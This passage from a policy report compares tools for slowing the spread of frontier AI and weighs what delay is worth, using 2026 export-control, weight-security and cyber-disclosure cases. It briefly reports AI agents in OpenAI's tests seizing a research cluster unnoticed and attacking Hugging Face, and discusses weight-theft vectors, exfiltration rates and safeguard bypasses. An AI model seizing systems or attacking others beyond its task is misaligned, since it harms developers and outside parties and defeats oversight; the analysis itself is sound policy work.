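The United States now makes similar offers with chips. Its licences for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in those countries. Since July 2026, officials have reviewed most applications to ship advanced chips to the Emirates under a presumption of approval, and buyers on an approved list need no licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

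Commerce considered extending such terms to the whole world. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that the department withdrew in March 2026:

| Planned purchase | Conditions in the withdrawn draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Accelerated approval |
| Medium-sized installations | Prior authorisation, disclosure of the buyer's business and on-site inspections by American officials |
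| 200,000 chips or more for one organisation in one country | Security assurances between governments and investment in American AI infrastructure |

Even the easiest tier would have provided a lot of computing power. A thousand of these chips could repeat the computation behind Mistral Large 4 in roughly three months, and 200,000 could repeat the computation behind Grok 4 in about a month. The conditions also resemble a business deal more than the nuclear bargain. Inspections might make a country less likely to misuse its own data centres, but investing in American ones doesn't.

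Offering access to a hosted model is safer than offering chips because the supplier can withdraw access at any time, but customers know this too. At a summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could switch models off from one day to the next, it would harm both the economies that build on them and the American companies that sell them. Three days before the summit began, the US Commerce Department had switched off two of Anthropic's models in this way.

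Downloadable models make these offers less attractive. A government that dislikes American conditions can take a Chinese model with no inspections and no risk of losing access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the Emirates built their K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, although they are among America's closest partners in AI. Gomes, an adviser in Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without an acceptable alternative drive users to suppliers that nobody monitors, and suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services. This could work for governments and universities that need more computing power than they own, but not for criminals who want to avoid being monitored.

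An access bargain is strongest when it offers chips in large quantities that a buyer can't get elsewhere. It may also be needed to sustain a supplier agreement, since countries that get nothing in return have little reason to help catch smugglers.

### Guarding the weights

Countries keep fissile material in vaults protected by fences and armed guards. If somebody steals a few kilograms, the owner can notice that its inventory is short, and the police can recover the material. A thief can copy a model file and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing, and recovering one copy doesn't help if the thief has made another.

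The standard scale for this protection comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
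| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies, limiting which employees and programs can read them, and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. RAND judged that developers could not reach SL5 without years of work and help from governments.

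Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic, though this helps only if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, they included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to leave, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A busy service needs a higher limit, though. If 10,000 servers each send 8 kilobytes of text per second, their combined traffic is 80 megabytes per second. A thief who could hide the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about two weeks to copy a terabyte, or half as long if the file were compressed to half the size.

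Anthropic said that it designed those protections mainly for attackers without the resources of a state, which is closer to SL3 than to SL5. No developer seems to have claimed publicly that it meets SL5. The best public evidence from 2026 is mixed. Criminals tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, according to Anthropic, but OpenAI's own agents took control of one of its research clusters in July before the company noticed. Although no weights were stolen and outside attackers would have had to get in first, the incident suggests that a determined state could easily have overcome OpenAI's internal defences.

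Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Processors that keep data encrypted while they work came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. They also conclude that laboratories face state attackers that no company can handle alone. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but RAND's independent reviewers knew this when they checked the paper.

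Weight security is the only tool here that prevents the first copy, so it helps only while the model is secret. It can't protect anyone from a model whose developer publishes it.

### Licences for weights

The United States has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret since 1946, even when a private person works them out independently. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Secrecy had still helped for decades, partly because a reader of the article would also have needed fissile material and a large engineering effort to build a bomb.

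The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the same idea to weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any other country, and officials would by default refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. According to National Law Review, the rule also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used American-designed chips. Under the rule, cloud companies were also to treat it as a warning sign if a customer based in certain countries wanted help training such a model.

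The exemptions were wide. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and some allied countries could send their weights to most destinations under an exception. Open-weight models needed no licence, and neither did closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. A closed model would therefore stop needing a licence once an open-weight model overtook it, typically after four to ten months. This avoided restricting capabilities that anyone could download, but it also shows how little a government can do about weights once an equivalent is public.

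The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration cited the burden on companies, the harm to innovation and the anger of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. These objections fit the limits on chips better than the control on weights, which would have affected few companies. But others did object to limiting models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in comments to the government that American developers need users worldwide because the data from that use helps them improve their models.

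The control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months without effect. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. Commerce formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricts remote access to chips.

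### Switching off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026, between those two events, Commerce tried a stricter control. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic believed Commerce acted because of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. It could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected that no developer could release a new model under this standard.

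On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable came back with additional safeguards, but only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

The legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) adds that export controls are meant for goods and information that cross borders, whereas these weights never left the United States.

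In practice, though, the order worked within hours. No nuclear supplier could remove a reactor abroad overnight. A government can cut off access to a model this quickly only while every copy is on the developer's computers, so access controls depend entirely on keeping the weights secure. They also affect millions of harmless users along with the few dangerous ones.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

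Once a model is public, American officials can only try to influence who uses it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Civilian federal agencies already exclude DeepSeek. The administration is considering a milder step that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

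A general ban would face several obstacles. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says a ban could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the models are freely available online. Start-ups also depend on these models. In August, 60% of the American requests that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies that run a model on their own servers don't appear in OpenRouter's figures and would also be hard for inspectors to detect.

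Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House report vague about the security risks and prefers the report's proposal to support American open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would not limit misuse, since anyone could download the American models too. It might also shorten the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Whether a restriction works therefore depends on its purpose. Procurement rules can keep Chinese software out of a ministry or a power company, because those organisations obey the law and keep records, but they can't keep a model away from criminals or foreign states. Only the developer or its government can do that, by withholding the next model. The Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, which would restrict the spread of capable weights far more than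 any American law on their use.

### Seizures and sanctions

In October 2003, American and British intelligence services had a German ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The seizure was one reason, and it exposed the network that supplied the parts. A centrifuge plant also needs many specialised components that fit together, so losing one shipment can hold up the whole project.

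AI chips are interchangeable, so a smuggler who loses a shipment loses only that share of the total. Gomes cites a US case from December 2025 against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That sum would buy about 3,700 H200s at 2025 server prices, which is less than 3% of the middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Investigators can raise the price of smuggled chips and scare off some middlemen, but they would have to catch a much larger share of shipments to stop a frontier training run.

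Sanctions work on companies that need foreign customers, banks or suppliers. A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the US government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly distil American models, and consider putting them on a trade blacklist (The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The threat of blacklisting could deter a developer such as Moonshot, which sells access to its models abroad. But a model already trained by distillation would keep what it had learned, and Moonshot could respond by giving more of its models away.

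### Sabotage and deterrence

Governments have also attacked nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq secretly expanded its weapons work. Around 2010 the malicious program Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran later installed many more.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability between great powers. It assumes that a state with far superior AI could dominate or disarm its rivals, or lose control of the system, so rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert attacks on the training software, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none gains by racing ahead. The paper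 calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers. It recommends agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

One advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to trust a rival's promises. Frontier training also happens at large, fragile sites. A cluster that could train a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would need about 160,000 H100s. Replacing them would cost about $7 billion, and the factories that make them are already fully booked.

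Copying weakens the threat, however. Developers regularly save the state of a training run. If an attack destroys a data centre on day 60 of a 90-day run, a developer with a saved copy elsewhere has only 30 days of work left once it finds other chips. Covert sabotage might do more damage, because a developer that discovers altered code or data may not know which saved copies it can trust. Once training is complete, bombing the data centre doesn't remove the model.

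A more fundamental objection is that deterrence needs a threshold that governments can see being crossed. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined the AI capability that would justify attacking a data centre. Progress may also come from better methods or from reinforcement learning spread across many sites, neither of which satellites can see. A government might therefore strike too late, or attack a commercial project out of misplaced suspicion. If the target were a nuclear power, it might not believe that the attacker meant to stop at a data centre.

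Fear of sabotage could also lead developers to hide their clusters, move them underground or finish faster. The same fear would make inspections harder to agree on, because the list of sites that inspectors need is also a list of targets. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted want the American government to deter the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as stabilising. Both policies can exist at once, but a state that protects its data centres removes the vulnerability on which that stability depends.

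Sabotage looks most useful as a last resort against one large project that other governments have good evidence about. It has no effect on the spread of finished models to small groups, because those groups have no facilities worth attacking.

### The tools compared

| Tool | What it acts on | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agreement | Chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | States that want their own chip industry | One supplier refuses, or the buyer stockpiles or learns to build its own |
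| Access in return for restraint | Chips and hosted models | States and companies that want to buy openly | Buyers break the conditions or choose an open-weight model |
| Chip register and inspections | Chips in large numbers | Owners of large data centres | Chips stay off the register, or one server is enough |
| Weight security | Secret weights | Thieves, up to the level that the defences can stop | One successful theft, or the developer publishes the model |
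| Licences for closed weights | Transfers of weights abroad | Developers that obey the law | Theft, or an equal open-weight model |
| Control of hosted access | Use of models on the developer's computers | All customers, harmless or not | Stolen accounts, leaked weights or a court ruling |
| Limits on using open-weight models | Purchasing and disclosure | Public bodies and law-abiding companies | Private copies remain in use |
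| Seizures | Chips in transit | Smugglers and their customers | Most shipments get through |
| Sanctions | Trade and finance | Companies with business abroad | The target does without, or its government retaliates |
| Sabotage and deterrence | Large training sites | Great powers and their developers | Saved copies, hidden progress, mistaken attacks or war |

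## If controls only delay, what is the delay worth?

Most controls on chips and weights postpone the spread of a capability by months, and a few by years. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. It could give defenders time to prepare, or keep open the option of stopping AI development later. It could also be worth little, because society has to build the same defences anyway and the controls also do harm.

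### Time for defenders to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced models could help terrorists, but thinks governments can't keep such models from them indefinitely. A rule can target the best models of the day or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A terrorist needs only the fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

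She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it:

length of buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

Holding back a new model's weights delays the spread of any dangerous skills it has, and testing models for those skills lets defenders forecast the spread earlier. Toner supports both. A forecast that comes two months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a two-month delay, without keeping anyone from using the model.

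Her examples of preparation include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a new drug takes years to develop. The open-weight lag of four to ten months is therefore long enough for some defences against hacking but far too short for most medical ones.

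Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments find it harder to control which models exist and how far they spread as more developers appear, so they should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Two of the five authors, Heim and Anderljung, also helped write the case for governing compute, so the same people can support both approaches.

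Preparation goes faster if defenders can use a new model before attackers can. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers might be able to defend others even after their lead in quality has shrunk, because they can run more copies than an attacker. Toner warns that the buffer could still be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

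### How defenders used their head start in 2026

Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would withhold the model from the public and let about 50 organisations use it to find flaws in important software. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that other models would soon have the same abilities.

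By mid-June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 could find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview in some tests, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026). Building a working attack is harder. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in late August, after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). On a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that comparable models "have now arrived". Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests a somewhat longer head start for hacking in general.

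The table compares this head start with how long software takes to repair. The repair times come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026, except for the one in the last row, which comes from *php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the announcement until an open-weight model found flaws about as well | About 10 weeks |
| From the announcement until an open-weight model built attacks about as often | About 20 weeks |
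| Average time to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks |
| Customary wait before publishing an unpatched flaw | 90 days |
| Customary wait after a patch, so that users can install it | About 45 days |
| Time until neglected systems get the patch | Months or years |

Twenty weeks is enough time to repair a flaw if a maintainer patches it in two weeks and users install the patch within 45 days, which adds up to less than nine weeks. But the two-week average presumably covers only flaws that somebody had already patched. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

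By that date, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers averaged about 3.2 patches a day between the two dates. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take nearly four years to clear, and an extra month of restricted access would have produced only about a hundred more patches.

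The real backlog is probably smaller. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The pace may be rising too, since the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in September. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because attackers could use them.

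Companies that repair their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Nobody seems to have published how many they fixed. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

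OpenAI also released its GPT-6 Astra model in stages. There seem to be no comparable figures on patches for Astra, but there is a relevant case involving an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, a researcher with early access to Sol through OpenAI's Daybreak programme disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 69% of websites whose server language can be identified. The researcher had worked with PHP's maintainers on a patch. Many servers remained unpatched, yet by 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks.

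Hacktron gave five models a working attack on these flaws and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated system. Two restricted or hosted models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded within hours. The three open-weight models failed, but one of them, GLM-5.3, got part of the way. Restricted access may therefore have protected some unpatched servers, though Hacktron also suggests that many criminals don't see how to make money from such attacks.

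Several other critical disclosures came at about the same time, and people began to talk of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system was working. But every published patch shows attackers where a flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. Early access can therefore temporarily increase the danger if defenders publish patches faster than users install them.

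### Building the defences anyway

If controls are likely to delay the spread of AI for less time than users take to install patches, a hospital may gain more from a better IT department than from chip inspections abroad. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that governments should respond to catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

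In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation delays the spread of AI by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license access to hosted ones, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. These rules would mostly burden developers and ordinary users. They would also depend on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them.

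A control that causes a short delay can also hold back a technology that defenders need. Encryption is one example. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After courts and officials undid the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws for years. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download such tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is weaker for Mythos Preview because it can both find a flaw and turn it into an attack, while a fuzzer usually leaves the second step to a person.

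Resilience can also work against attackers who don't use AI. Someone building a biological weapon needs materials with or without AI, so companies can screen DNA orders and governments can track dangerous substances. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying experts to look for flaws in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security staff of their own.

They accept some forms of delay. They consider chip export controls a modest intervention and say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Toner mainly about how much effort delay deserves. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, which would leave time to build defences. But attackers can move faster than the wider economy, as both authors acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise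 a company before using a new tool.

Their own account of American politics gives a reason to value delay more than they do. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, and they admit that the federal government is bad at this. An extra month is more useful when defences take longer to build, but if nobody is building them, the delay only postpones the damage.

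Restrictions on releases also don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that some of the most serious future risks might come from internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were running in OpenAI's own tests.

### Keeping the option of stopping

In his August 2026 paper, Barnett values delay for another reason. He asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they one day decided to. A delay could then be worthwhile even if nobody used it to improve defences, because governments would have longer to reach that decision and agree on inspections.

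Barnett thinks it is feasible to restrain training under rules like those in his institute's draft treaty, as long as governments can find and inspect the large clusters. People could keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build another model that could, or do either after someone modifies it.

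Once a developer trains such a model, governments would have to control inference as well, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult because the model can run on a few GPUs. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and a developer could secretly keep one. At present, no government could prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

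Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how easily they could reverse each one:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating the monitoring systems |
| Training thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods and longer reasoning | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | – |
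| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments can change their minds about inspections, but they can't undo the discovery of a better training method. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. He would start now with cheaper steps, such as tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it.

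Falling training costs set a time limit on his plan. The time before developers can train a given model without exceeding the treaty's compute threshold is:

years = ln(operations needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)

At about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a model like Grok 4 is now over the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ by a factor of 500.

| Yearly efficiency factor | Years until a model like Grok 4 fits under the threshold |
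|---|---|
| 1.5 (if research restrictions work) | 15 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 1.5 |

The factor of 1.5 only illustrates what restrictions on research might achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan fear such restrictions more than any other consequence of nonproliferation.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, for example how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that governments might work for years to preserve an option that has already disappeared.

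### What would favour one answer over another

Each answer depends on assumptions about attack and defence, and about how fast costs fall:

| Use of the delay | Attack and defence | Falling costs | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare defences (Toner) | Defenders can catch up if they start early | Fast, but with a useful gap before a capability spreads | Defenders install most patches before an open-weight equivalent appears |
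| Little, since resilience matters more (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Defenders can gain as much from new tools as attackers do, if they invest | Too fast for denial to last | Well-defended organisations suffer little even after dangerous models spread |
| Preserve the option of stopping (Barnett) | Some capabilities have no adequate defence | Slow enough, or slowed enough, for thresholds to hold for years | Models become hard to control, and efficiency gains stay near the low estimates |

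Evidence about which flaws attackers use could help decide between Toner's answer and Kapoor and Narayanan's. If most victims had ignored a patch for months, a longer delay would have helped them little, and governments should spend more on getting patches installed. If most attacks used flaws that defenders were still repairing, a few more months of restricted access would have prevented some of the damage. The PHP case doesn't settle this yet, because the open-weight models in Hacktron's test couldn't carry out the attack. If a later open-weight model can and there are still few victims, that would be better evidence for resilience.

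Barnett's answer depends most on evidence about AI research and control. Toner says her argument doesn't cover systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to them. If models began to produce much better successors with little human help, patched software would be a poor defence. The same models could also weaken compute thresholds by making training more efficient.
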